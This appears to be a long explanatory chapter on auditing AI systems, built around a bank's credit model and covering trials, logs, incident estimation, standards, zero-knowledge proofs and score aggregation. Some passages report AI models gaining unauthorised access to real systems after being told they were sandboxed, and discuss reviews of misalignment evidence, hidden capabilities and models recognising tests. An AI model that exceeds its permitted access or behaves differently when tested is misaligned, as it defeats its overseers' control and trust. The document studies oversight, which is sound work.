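Predictions of an AI system's effects before it is used are uncertain, partly because those effects depend on how people use it. Three randomised trials of AI tutors, all reported in 2026, suggest how much use matters. Access to the tutor was randomly assigned, so estimating its effect doesn't require assuming that the groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends.

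In Sierra Leone, teachers led pupils in using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. If scores follow a bell curve, that moves a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Stronger pupils gained most, so the tutor probably widened the gap between them and weaker pupils.

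*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the learning platform Khan Academy with an AI tutor. The gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. Pupils seldom used the tutor.

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors at a US university. Access to the AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a median student to about the 36th percentile.

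An auditor assessing one tutor could draw a narrow conclusion from each trial. The first supports the claim that the Gemini tutor can raise maths scores when teachers lead its use for eight weeks, but not the claim that it helps a child who uses it alone at home. Google is also reporting on its own product, so an auditor would want the data. The Tennessee result is mainly evidence about take-up. If one pupil in ten uses a tutor and gains 0.3 standard deviations, the average gain over all pupils is 0.03, so a small average effect doesn't show that the tutor is useless to those who use it. The Tennessee result does refute any claim that installing the tutor is enough. The university result is a good reason not to introduce a tutor in the same way elsewhere without a trial, but it doesn't show on its own whether students learned less or whether the tutor changed how they worked on graded tasks.

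The trials differ in age group, subject, software and outcome, so the way people used the tutors may not explain the whole contrast. Still, they suggest that a claim about a tutor, like one about robustness, must include the conditions under which it holds, such as who supervises the pupils and how many hours they use the tutor.

### Jobs

The evidence on jobs supports even fewer conclusions about a single system. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics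 (2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

These findings are less contradictory than they look, because hiring can fall while headcount stays the same if fewer people leave. If a company of 1,000 people used to lose and hire 100 a year and now loses and hires 80, it still has 1,000 people but takes on 20 fewer newcomers each year. The Canadian result provides a comparison, like the bank's other branches. If hiring also falls where AI can do little of the work, something else, such as a weak economy, must explain part of the decline. In all three countries, exposed occupations may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as how strongly they react to interest rates.

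For the auditor of the bank's credit model, the studies are background, because they group workers by occupation and cover every AI tool those workers might use. No auditor can calculate the model's share of the 19% from them. The American study would be a reason to ask whether the bank still trains junior loan officers. The French one is a reason to look at hiring as well as total staff, and the Canadian one is a reason to compare any decline with changes in departments that don't use the model.

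Inside the bank, the auditor may not need statistics, because documents can show the cause. For example, board minutes might record that the bank will hire 12 trainees instead of 20 because the model handles simple applications. ALTAI also includes questions about work that an auditor can check, such as whether the organisation informed and consulted workers and their representatives in advance, and whether it acted to counter the loss of skills. The auditor can ask the works council for its account and compare trainees' performance on unaided loan decisions over several years. These checks do not cover people at other banks, or young people who never applied because there were fewer places.

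### A matter for auditors or for governments?

Some effects are too small for any one audit to detect. Suppose every bank's credit model in a country pushes an extra 0.3% of refused applicants towards high-cost lenders. With 2 million refused applicants nationwide, that is 6,000 people, but an audit with a margin of error of 2.3 points would not detect the effect at any one bank. A statistics office or financial regulator can combine data from all the banks. The regulator can also limit what high-cost lenders charge, which may help more than any change to a credit model.

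An auditor paid by the company has no mandate to make political choices, such as whether a bank should employ fewer loan officers or how much political content a feed should carry. Pressure to reduce "harm to civic debate" could also lead a platform to suppress lawful opinions. The DSA addresses this danger by requiring companies to consider freedom of expression when they choose countermeasures.

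On the other hand, governments depend on evidence that often only the company can produce. TikTok can vary how often its feed repeats a theme and compare the results, and the bank can randomly choose which branches get the model first. Neither has much reason to do so if it isn't officially responsible for societal effects. Individual companies also control their own design choices, and leaving a feed's repetition to general policy would mean waiting for a law about something that engineers can change in a week.

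The stronger case is for dividing the work between auditors and public authorities. An auditor can reasonably judge whether a company looked for the effects of its own system with a method capable of finding them, whether its evidence measures what it is claimed to measure, and what the company did about the result. Parliaments and regulators should decide whether the combined effect of many systems is acceptable and what to do about it. The DSA audits fall short of even the auditor's part, because they mostly check only whether a company has a procedure for looking for effects.

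### The comparison questions for societal effects

When auditing explainability, auditors can change one input and rerun the model. They can't test effects on society this way, so they have to use a comparison group instead.

| | Effects of one system | DSA audits | Fundamental rights impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Difference in outcomes between people with and without the system | Mostly whether procedures for assessing and reducing risks exist and run | Whether the deployer foresaw harm to specific groups and planned for it |
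| Ground truth | None for what would have happened otherwise; a randomised comparison comes closest | For documents and procedures; not for harm to elections or mental health | None before use; later outcomes can refute a precise prediction |
| Unit and threshold | Percentage points or standard deviations, no agreed threshold | Opinions; one auditor's 5% error limit applies to procedures, not harm | None |
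| Access | Outcomes outside the organisation, and control over who gets the system first | Internal documents, systems and staff; simulated users for tests of exposure | The assessment, later monitoring data and the people affected |
| Ways to sway the result | Choosing the comparison group or denominator afterwards; introducing the system everywhere at once | Setting easy benchmarks; replacing a critical auditor | Describing risks vaguely; leaving out a group |

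## Accountability and the organisation behind the system

To audit accountability, an auditor examines the bank rather than its credit model. Somebody at the bank has to approve each version of the model, notice when it goes wrong and answer the people it turned down. Most of the evidence is in documents, logs and interviews. Beyond reading this evidence, an auditor can test many of these controls by using them, for example by filing a complaint and waiting for the reply.

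### Who is responsible for what

DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by the European Commission's digital department, covers four responsibilities that the EU's code for general-purpose AI models requires providers to allocate. The code doesn't apply to the bank's credit model, but the bank could divide the work in the same way:

| Responsibility | Who might hold it at the bank |
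|---|---|
| Risk ownership | The head of lending, who manages the model's risks from day to day |
| Support and monitoring | The risk department, which advises the head of lending and tracks the risks |
| Oversight | A board committee |
| Assurance | Internal audit, which checks whether the arrangements work |

The code also requires providers to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

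An organisation chart is weak evidence that the division of responsibilities works. The auditor can interview five managers separately and ask each of them who could switch the model off tonight. If they give three different names, the bank probably couldn't do it quickly. The auditor should also look for occasions when people used their powers, such as a release that the risk department delayed. The chart may also hide conflicts of interest. If the head of lending earns a bonus for every loan and also approves new versions of the model, applicants have no independent protection from the bank's sales targets.

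### The risk file

The risk file lists what could go wrong with the system, how likely and how serious each risk is, what the bank does about it, and who is responsible for doing it. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the system's life, so the bank should update the file as it learns more.

The auditor can check the risk file in two ways. The first is to take ten problems that the bank already knows about, such as the model's accuracy of at most 62% under a worst-case search, and look for them in the file. If six are missing, the people who run the tests aren't talking to the people who keep the file. The second is to take ten risks from the file and test whether the measure against each one works. The auditor can also look at the file's edit history. If the bank made all its changes in the fortnight before the audit, it wrote the file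 for the auditor.

Safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic then revised one of its earlier risk ratings for the worse. A risk file that lists a classifier as a safeguard should therefore give the date someone last confirmed it was running.

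### Reconstructing 50 refusals

Logs should tie each decision to a model version and its data. To test whether they do, the auditor draws 50 past refusals at random and tries to reconstruct each one:

1. Draw the sample from the letters the bank sent to applicants. A sample drawn from the log can't reveal refusals that the log left out.
2. Find the log entry, with the time, the model version, the inputs, the score and the approval threshold.
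3. Load the stored copy of that version and rerun it on the logged inputs.
4. Compare the inputs with the application form and with the credit record as it stood that day.
5. Trace the version to its training data and to the person who approved its release.

| Stage | Refusals still traceable |
|---|---|
| Log entry found | 48 of 50 |
| Model version identified and still available | 45 |
| Same score on rerunning | 42 |
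| Inputs match the original documents | 40 |
| Training data and release approval found | 39 |

The bank can fully trace 78% of the refusals, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. This result would refute a claim that it can trace at least 95%. Even 50 successes out of 50 would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 6%.

The reasons for the 11 failures are more useful than the percentage. Three scores might differ because the log links to each applicant's current credit record instead of storing the values from the day of the decision. The bank could fix the logging within a week, but it couldn't recover the old values. Two other refusals might fail because somebody mistyped an income, so the bank may owe those applicants a new decision.

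The AI Act generally requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other laws set different rules. If a bank keeps its logs for only six months, an applicant who complains after eight may find that the evidence has gone.

Somebody could also alter the logs. One safeguard is a hash chain, in which every entry includes a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. Changing an old entry then breaks the link to the next one. Somebody with full control of the log could still rebuild the whole chain, so the bank should regularly deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider. A hash chain doesn't detect entries that were false when they were written.

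The chatbot's answers are harder to reconstruct because they vary from one run to the next, and the supplier may have withdrawn the version that wrote them. The log should contain the complete conversation, the instructions the bank gave the chatbot and the name of the version. The auditor can then confirm what the chatbot wrote, but may not be able to reproduce it.

Reconstructing a decision shows how the bank reached it, but not whether it was right. The bank could trace all 50 refusals perfectly even if every applicant it refused would have repaid.

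### Incident reports

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory fault in the credit model could count even if nobody is physically hurt. Auditors can easily check whether the bank reported known incidents on time, but it is harder to find incidents the bank never noticed.

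An auditor can estimate that number by searching independently. Say the bank's register contains 12 incidents, and the auditor's own search of logs and complaints finds 10, of which 6 are also in the register. The auditor's search found half of the registered incidents. If it also found half of all incidents, the total is

$$\frac{12\times 10}{6}=20.$$

The two searches together found 16 incidents, so about four are probably still missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that the searches are independent, but both tend to miss incidents that are hard to find, so the true number is probably higher.

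Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and the risks they pose, Anthropic discovered a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

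Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is much better evidence than the original scan, but both searches relied on AI to recognise incidents and could have missed the same ones. Anthropic found the missing transcripts while preparing to share its records, which shows one benefit of outside scrutiny.

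### Filing test complaints

Redress means that people harmed by the system can get the harm put right. The auditor can test it by submitting 40 complaints from invented applicants, without telling the complaints staff which ones they are. Twenty concern refusals with a planted fault, such as another customer's debts in the file, and the other 20 concern sound refusals. The auditor removes the invented records afterwards.

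Suppose 38 replies arrive within one month, the GDPR's normal time limit when somebody contests an automated decision. The typical reply takes nine days. But the bank corrects only 7 of the 20 faulty refusals, or 35%, with a margin of error of 21 points. In the other 13 cases, it sends a letter confirming the mistake but doesn't correct it. This complaints process would have done well in an audit that measured only response times.

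The auditor should then look at what happened after the seven corrections. If one applicant's file contained somebody else's debts, other files may have the same fault, and most of those applicants will never complain. A good process includes a search for those files. A low number of complaints isn't reassuring in itself, because refused applicants may not know they can complain. The auditor can read 30 refusal letters and count how many explain how to complain.

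### What EN 18286 adds to ISO/IEC 42001

Two standards describe how an organisation should manage this. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers AI management systems and applies to any organisation that provides or uses products or services with AI (Standards.ie, *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026*, 2026). EN 18286:2026 covers quality management under the AI Act, and CEN-CENELEC intends it mainly for organisations that put high-risk systems on the market or into service. It is now a harmonised standard because the Official Journal has published its reference, as the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*).

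Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286*, a presentation for the British standards body BSI, explain the differences:

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the auditor | Does the organisation govern its AI responsibly? | Does the provider's quality management ensure that each system complies with the AI Act? |
| Object | The organisation and its management system | A defined set of AI systems, with evidence for each |
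| Origin of the duties | A general framework, with controls the organisation can select | Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management |
| After release | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | Monitoring of each system, plus reports of serious incidents |

EN 18286 has two layers. One covers leadership, planning, staff skills and records, and overlaps heavily with ISO/IEC 42001. The other covers each system from conception to retirement. The provider must develop a strategy for complying with the Act, set requirements for the system, check that it meets them, manage its data, write the technical documentation and instructions, and monitor it in use. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) adds that the standard also covers suppliers, changes to the system and consultation on fundamental rights.

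EN 18286 uses "quality" in an unusual sense, tying it to legal requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. In the ISO 9000 family of standards, a product has quality if it meets the requirements of customers and other interested parties. A credit model that satisfies the bank's managers but discriminates against applicants could meet a narrow commercial definition of quality while failing the one in EN 18286.

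If the bank developed its credit model itself, it is the provider, and EN 18286 is the more relevant standard. The case for using EN 18286 is weaker for the chatbot, which isn't high-risk. Naderi and colleagues estimate that an auditor can fully assess about 47% of the clauses for a provider of a system that isn't high-risk. Another 37% need reinterpretation, and the remaining 16% lose their content because the legal duties behind them don't apply. BSI sells certification, so it has an interest in demand for both standards, but this estimate is a fairly candid account of the limits.

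An EN 18286 certificate would be evidence that the bank sets requirements for its model and checks that the model meets them. The standard isn't a procedure for assessing the product itself, so an auditor would still have to ask whether those requirements are strict enough.

### Can a sound procedure produce a harmful system?

The main objection to auditing organisations is that one can follow all its procedures while its AI system treats people unfairly. A bank could appoint a responsible manager, keep perfect logs and answer every complaint on time while its model refuses twice as many creditworthy people in one group as in another. If the bank never set a criterion for that gap, none of its procedures has failed.

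Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, explained in *The Audit Society* (1997) why audits tend to overlook such problems. Auditors can rarely inspect all of an organisation's work, so they check its internal controls instead. The organisation responds by producing records that are easy to check. Over time, auditors can end up auditing the records rather than the work, and everybody takes comfort from the records even if the work is poor.

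This could happen at the bank within three years. In the first year, the auditor reconstructs 50 refusals and finds 11 failures. In the second, the bank introduces a monthly log review, with a form for the reviewer to sign. In the third, the auditor finds 12 signed forms and records a pass, without reconstructing any refusals. The audits under the Digital Services Act fit Power's account well, since companies did best on the duty to keep documents.

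The best argument for auditing an organisation's procedures is that only procedures cover future versions of its system. If a bank releases ten versions of its model a year and the auditor tests one, the test gives direct evidence only about that version. The quality of the other nine depends on how the bank tests and approves them.

This is a good reason to audit procedures, but by testing them rather than reading forms. The auditor can give the release team a version with a known defect, such as one that misreads monthly incomes as annual ones, and see whether the team blocks it. Ten such versions with different defects would show which kinds of fault the procedure catches. If the team blocks all four versions with accuracy faults but approves all three that discriminate, the bank's procedure works for accuracy but not for fairness. The test answers part of Power's criticism because it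 measures what the procedure achieves. The bank could still prepare for the defects it expects, so the auditor should change them every time.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI companies have begun to publish long arguments that their models are safe enough, and outsiders have begun to audit those arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long. One part covers misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic divides the argument in this part into eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

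*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* is an October assessment for METR by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the overall risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

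The reviewers used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't check its statements against the underlying records. They described their review as relatively lightweight. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions.

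The reviewers are largely critical of Anthropic's evidence, although they think its conclusion is probably true. In May, METR (2026) had reached a similarly split verdict on an earlier risk report about whether models could automate research. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Reporting only that METR agreed with Anthropic would leave out both findings.

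Giving auditors more access doesn't necessarily give the public more information. In November METR published two documents based on extensive non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, but readers have to trust its judgement of the redacted evidence.

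Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of auditing such claims. Companies don't yet make structured, standardised statements about risk that an outsider can cleanly verify or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Anthropic's eight claims are a step towards that structure. But "expected harm is low" is still much harder to refute than the bank's claim of 84% accuracy, so for now the verdict depends heavily on the auditor's judgement.

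### Proving compliance without showing the model

Cryptography may ease the conflict between secrecy and scrutiny. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for using such proofs in AI audits, with financial risk models as its example.

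Suppose the bank wants to prove Ms Novak's score of 48 without revealing its model. It starts by giving the auditor a commitment, a kind of sealed fingerprint that binds the bank to one exact set of weights. It then proves that it knows a secret $w$ for which

$$C(x,w)=y.$$

Here $x$ is the public input (the application data and the commitment), $w$ is the set of weights, and $y$ is the score. $C$ is the whole calculation, including a check that the weights match the commitment, rewritten as additions and multiplications. Some steps in a neural network, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, don't fit that form, so the proof shows that each pair of input and output for these steps appears in a table fixed in advance. The auditor can check the proof without rerunning the model.

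Zero-knowledge proofs can also cover other calculations. Amsterdam ran the journalists' code on its welfare data and gave them only the totals, which they had to trust. The city could have used a zero-knowledge proof to show that the totals came from the agreed code and from data it had committed to beforehand.

The main burden is the heavy computation needed to generate a proof. Scaramuzza and colleagues found that the overhead of coordinating the process was stable and became negligible for larger models. They recommend full proofs for audits on demand, such as a check of 50 disputed refusals, and methods that need less computation for a constant stream of decisions.

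One way to reduce the computation is to prove only a random sample of the decisions. Suppose the bank secretly used a different model for 200 of 10,000 decisions. It couldn't produce a valid proof for any of those 200, so the auditor needs to select only one of them to detect the problem. If each decision has a 1% chance of selection, the auditor has an 87% chance ($1-0.99^{200}$) of selecting at least one. This works only if the bank doesn't know in advance which decisions the auditor will select. Another option is to run the model on special hardware that certifies what it has run, but then the auditor has to trust the hardware.

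A valid proof leaves many of an auditor's questions unanswered. If Ms Novak's file contains another customer's debts, the bank can still prove that its model calculated 48 from the wrong data. It can also prove 85% accuracy on a test set that it filled with easy cases. Proofs can cover fairness metrics too, but somebody still has to choose the metric and decide how large a gap is acceptable. Scaramuzza and colleagues therefore treat the proofs as evidence for an auditor to weigh against the legal requirements. The proofs are most useful when the auditor is unsure which model the bank ran, and they help little in judging whether the bank should have run it.

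### The comparison questions for accountability

To audit explanations, an auditor needs to know what happened inside the model, and there is rarely ground truth for that. When auditing accountability, the auditor has plenty of ground truth about records and deadlines, but much less about whether the organisation makes good decisions.

| | Logs and reconstruction | Incidents and redress | Responsibilities, risk file and management system | Zero-knowledge proofs |
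|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Share of past decisions the auditor can trace to a model version and its data | Incidents missed, time to answer complaints, share of planted faults corrected | Whether people use their powers and procedures stop known defects | Whether a stated calculation was carried out correctly |
| Ground truth | Yes, from letters, stored versions and original documents | Yes for planted faults and deadlines; the number of missed incidents is an estimate | Yes for planted defects; the quality of judgement is a matter of opinion | A proof, under its cryptographic assumptions |
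| Unit and threshold | Percentage, no agreed threshold | Days, with some legal limits; percentages without one | Conformity with a standard, no threshold for outcomes | Valid or invalid |
| Access | Logs, old model versions, training records and letters | Raw logs, the incident register and the complaints process | Documents, staff and the release process | The proof and the commitment, but not the model |
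| Ways to sway the result | Supplying the sample; deleting old versions | Recognising test complaints; defining incidents narrowly | Writing records for the audit; preparing for expected defects | Committing to chosen data; proving only convenient statements |

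## Combining the findings into one verdict

An audit of all seven requirements produces results in percentage points, kilowatt-hours, days and several other units, but the bank's board will want a single verdict on whether the credit model is trustworthy. Auditors can combine the results in several ways, and the same system can pass under one method and fail under another.

### How an average hides a failure

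Suppose an auditor converts the bank's results into scores from 0 to 1. One requirement gets 0.95, five get 0.9 and fairness gets 0.4. The average is

$$\frac{0.95+5\times 0.9+0.4}{7}\approx 0.84.$$

If the pass mark is 0.8, the model passes, and it would pass even with a fairness score of 0.15. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) compares summary scores to a course grade and warns that in the worst case they hide critical information. Good marks in algebra can reasonably make up for a student's weak essay, but good record-keeping at the bank doesn't make up for the model refusing creditworthy people in group B.

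The other six scores average 0.908, so giving fairness extra weight brings the total below 0.8 only if fairness carries more than 21% of the weight, compared with 14% in a plain average. *ComplAI* (2022), a framework that adds up weighted scores for explainability, robustness, fairness and other properties, expects an organisation's own experts to set the weights, so a bank that already knew its results could choose 20% and keep its total above 0.8.

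| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of at least 0.8 | 0.84 | Pass |
| Average with 25% of the weight on fairness, at least 0.8 | 0.78 | Fail |
| At least 0.7 on every requirement | 0.4 on fairness | Fail |
| Profile of seven scores | Lowest score 0.4 | None |

Converting the findings into scores also involves choices that the total doesn't show. If a 20-point gap in approving creditworthy people scores zero, the model's 10-point gap earns the bank 0.5, but if only a 50-point gap scores zero, it earns 0.8. Nobody has shown that either scale is right, or that 0.9 for privacy is as good as 0.9 for oversight.

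Missing results cause a similar problem. If the auditor couldn't assess one of the requirements that scored 0.9, leaving it out gives an average of 0.83, and counting it as zero gives 0.71.

The same problem turns up in real audits. In *A Multidimensional Approach to Ethical AI Auditing*, Teixeira, Cortés and colleagues (2025) tested models on the German Credit data, a set of 1,000 loan applications. They chose their own weights to combine five fairness measures into one bias score, where lower is better. One correction method cut the score for age from 7.25% to 3.66%, so anyone who read only the combined score would think bias had halved. The method reduced the gap in approval rates between younger and older applicants from 12.4 points to 0.4, but the gap in error rates grew from 27.4 points to 29.5. That increase may be due to chance, because the team held out only about 150 applications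 for each evaluation, roughly 22 of them from people under 25.

The formula as printed can't produce scores this low. Two of its terms put a ratio through a sigmoid function, which in its standard form returns at least 0.5 for any ratio of zero or more, so with the stated weights the total can't fall below 12%. The published scores presumably come from another version of the calculation.

### Minimum levels and profiles

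Setting a minimum level for each requirement prevents a good result on one from offsetting a bad result on another. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' AI agents by risk, combines an average with a similar safeguard. It scores twelve dimensions from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk). Eleven scores of 1 and one of 3 average only 1.17, so the framework also uses the highest score when setting the final risk tier.

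Auditors should check what a "worst-case" score really contains. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) takes a language model's worst response to each test item, but then averages these across a group of items. If nine items score 100 and one scores 0, the result is 90. The dashboard also lets users decide how much a model's capability should count against it. It combines the safety score $s$ with a capability score $c$ as

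$$\text{score}(w)=s^{1-w}(100-c)^{w}.$$

A model with a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 60 gets 90 if the user sets $w$ to 0, 60 if $w$ is 0.5, and 40 if $w$ is 1. At least the user can see and change the setting.

A profile shows the results side by side, often as a radar chart, without combining them into a total. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024) recommends charts that show each dimension separately because they can expose organisations that boast of responsible AI based on a few areas, such as privacy and security. But a profile doesn't determine whether the board should release the model.

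*A global scale comparison of risk aggregation in AI assessment frameworks* (2024) surveys how twelve frameworks combine their findings. The few with a formula take the highest risk, average the scores, or add some and subtract others, and none adjusts the formula to the system's use. The frameworks that do take the use into account leave the weighing to the assessor. A formula therefore gives the same answer every time, but it applies equally to a film recommender and a credit model. Assessors can weigh that difference, though two of them may disagree about the same credit model.

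The bank's auditor would do best to report a separate result for each requirement, alongside the minimum level it must meet, and to say whether the evidence supports each claim, refutes it or leaves it undecided. An average is still useful for choosing between two versions of the system that both meet every minimum.

### False alarms across several checks

Minimum levels have a weakness that averages largely avoid. Any check based on a sample will sometimes fail a sound system. If seven independent checks each do so 5% of the time, the share of sound systems that fail at least one is

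$$1-0.95^7\approx 30\%.$$

The framework by Buscemi and colleagues has 11 tests. If each has a 5% error rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one error is 43%. Checks that use the same applicants aren't independent, and their errors often coincide, which lowers this chance. For seven checks with the same error rate, it can never exceed 35%, the sum of the separate rates.

The auditor can make each check more lenient, so that it fails a sound system only 0.7% of the time. This brings the overall false-alarm rate back to about 5%, but the checks then miss more real faults. A check that caught a certain fault 80% of the time would now catch it about 51% of the time (assuming normally distributed errors). To get back to 80%, the auditor needs roughly 75% more test cases.

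Another option is to repeat any failed check on fresh data and count only a second failure. A sound system then fails at least one of the seven checks about 1.7% of the time, and the check catches the fault 64% of the time. The auditor must set the number of repeats beforehand. If the bank can keep retesting until the model passes, a model with this fault has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

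Whether a false alarm or a missed fault matters more depends on the requirement. A false alarm about discrimination may delay a sound model by a few weeks, whereas a missed fault can lead to hundreds of people being unfairly denied a loan. For fairness, the auditor should probably keep the stricter check and treat a first failure as a reason to investigate.

### Conflicts that developers should document

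Sometimes a system fails one requirement because its developer tried to meet another. Under the Guidelines, developers should identify the interests at stake in such conflicts, evaluate each trade-off by its risk to ethical principles and fundamental rights, and document the reasons for their decision. Whoever decides is accountable for the choice and should keep reviewing it. If no trade-off is ethically acceptable, the system shouldn't go ahead in that form. The Guidelines also treat some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, which means they can't be balanced against anything. *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* reproduces the heading for documenting trade-offs from the pilot version of the group's questionnaire.

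Credit scoring offers several examples. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, list four:

- More data about applicants usually makes a model more accurate, but data minimisation and fairness both require leaving some of it out.
- Equal approval rates conflict with accurate prediction if the historical data are themselves unfair.
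- The most accurate model may be one that even experts can't interpret.
- Controls that let staff intervene may give attackers another way in.

A developer can also plead a trade-off that doesn't exist. To check, the auditor compares the versions the bank tried:

| Version | Accuracy | Gap in approval of creditworthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 85.0% | 10 points |
| Without postcodes | 84.8% | 4 points |
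| Simple scorecard | 83.0% | 8 points |

The scorecard is less accurate than the version without postcodes and has a larger gap, so neither measure gives the bank a reason to choose it, though it may be easier to explain. Of the other two versions, one is 0.2 points more accurate and the other has a gap 6 points smaller, so the bank has to defend its choice between them. If its records show only the current model, the auditor can't tell whether the bank looked for anything better.

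### What experiments have found

**Robustness and accuracy.** Teixeira and colleagues also trained an attacker to make small, plausible changes to loan applications. They measured how well each model ranks good applicants above bad ones using the AUC, given here in percent, where guessing scores 50.

| Model | AUC without attack | AUC under attack | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 95.5 | 52.9 | 55% |
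| Random forest | 90.6 | 60.3 | 67% |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 89.2 | 55.7 | 62% |
| Logistic regression | 86.1 | 53.9 | 63% |
| Decision tree | 66.0 | 51.0 | 77% |

The model that performs best without an attack does little better than guessing under attack. The random forest scores 5 points lower in normal use but 7 points higher under attack. The decision tree retains the largest share of its score under attack only because its normal score is so low, and it is the worst model in both conditions. Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of the ratio between the two scores but expect developers to discard such models early. An auditor who includes the ratio in an average would still reward the worst model.

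These are five different types of model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer makes one model more robust. Experiments on image classifiers provide better evidence. In 2018, Madry, Makelov and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 95% to 87%, while its accuracy under attack rose from about 4% to 46%. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had reached about 94% on ordinary images and 74% under a stronger attack on the same data set, using larger networks and many more synthetic training images. The loss in accuracy had nearly disappeared, but the newer approach needed more computing power, which counts against environmental well-being. A trade-off that was unavoidable when the bank documented it may therefore be avoidable two years later.

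Differential privacy adds noise to a model's training. In a large group, many similar records push the model in the same direction and outweigh the noise, but in a small group they may not. In 2019, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found that a differentially private model for classifying gender from photographs was much less accurate on black faces than on white ones. In their experiments, accuracy generally fell most for groups where it was already lowest. This evidence is old and comes from image and text models, so the bank's auditor should train the credit model with and without differential privacy and compare error rates by group.

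A simpler calculation shows why size matters. Suppose the bank publishes only a noisy count of the creditworthy people it approved in each group. With the standard method for counts and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the noise stays within

$$\frac{\ln 20}{\varepsilon}\approx 30\text{ people}$$

The noise added to protect privacy changes a count by at most 30 people 95% of the time. For the 3,000 creditworthy people in group B, that is an error of up to 1 percentage point. For a group of 40, it is up to 75 points, which makes the figure useless. Weaker privacy protection, with an $\varepsilon$ of 1, reduces the error for the smaller group to 7.5 points.

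**Privacy and the data for a fairness audit.** The same calculation applies to an auditor who receives only protected totals, and auditors often worry most about small groups. An auditor who receives no data on protected traits is even worse off, as the gaps in New York's hiring audits showed. The conflict between privacy and fairness auditing is partly about who sees the data, so the bank can ease it by running the auditor's code on the full records inside its own systems, as Amsterdam did for the journalists.

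### Five methods for the whole list

Several teams have tried to cover all or most of the requirements with one method.

The Fraunhofer catalogue starts with an estimate of how much damage a failure could do in each of six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor skips any dimension with a low need for protection, but reliability can't be rated low, so it is always assessed. For the remaining dimensions, the developer analyses the risks, sets criteria with target ranges, and documents measures and tests. The catalogue prescribes no thresholds, because a level that suits one application would be too strict or too lax for another.

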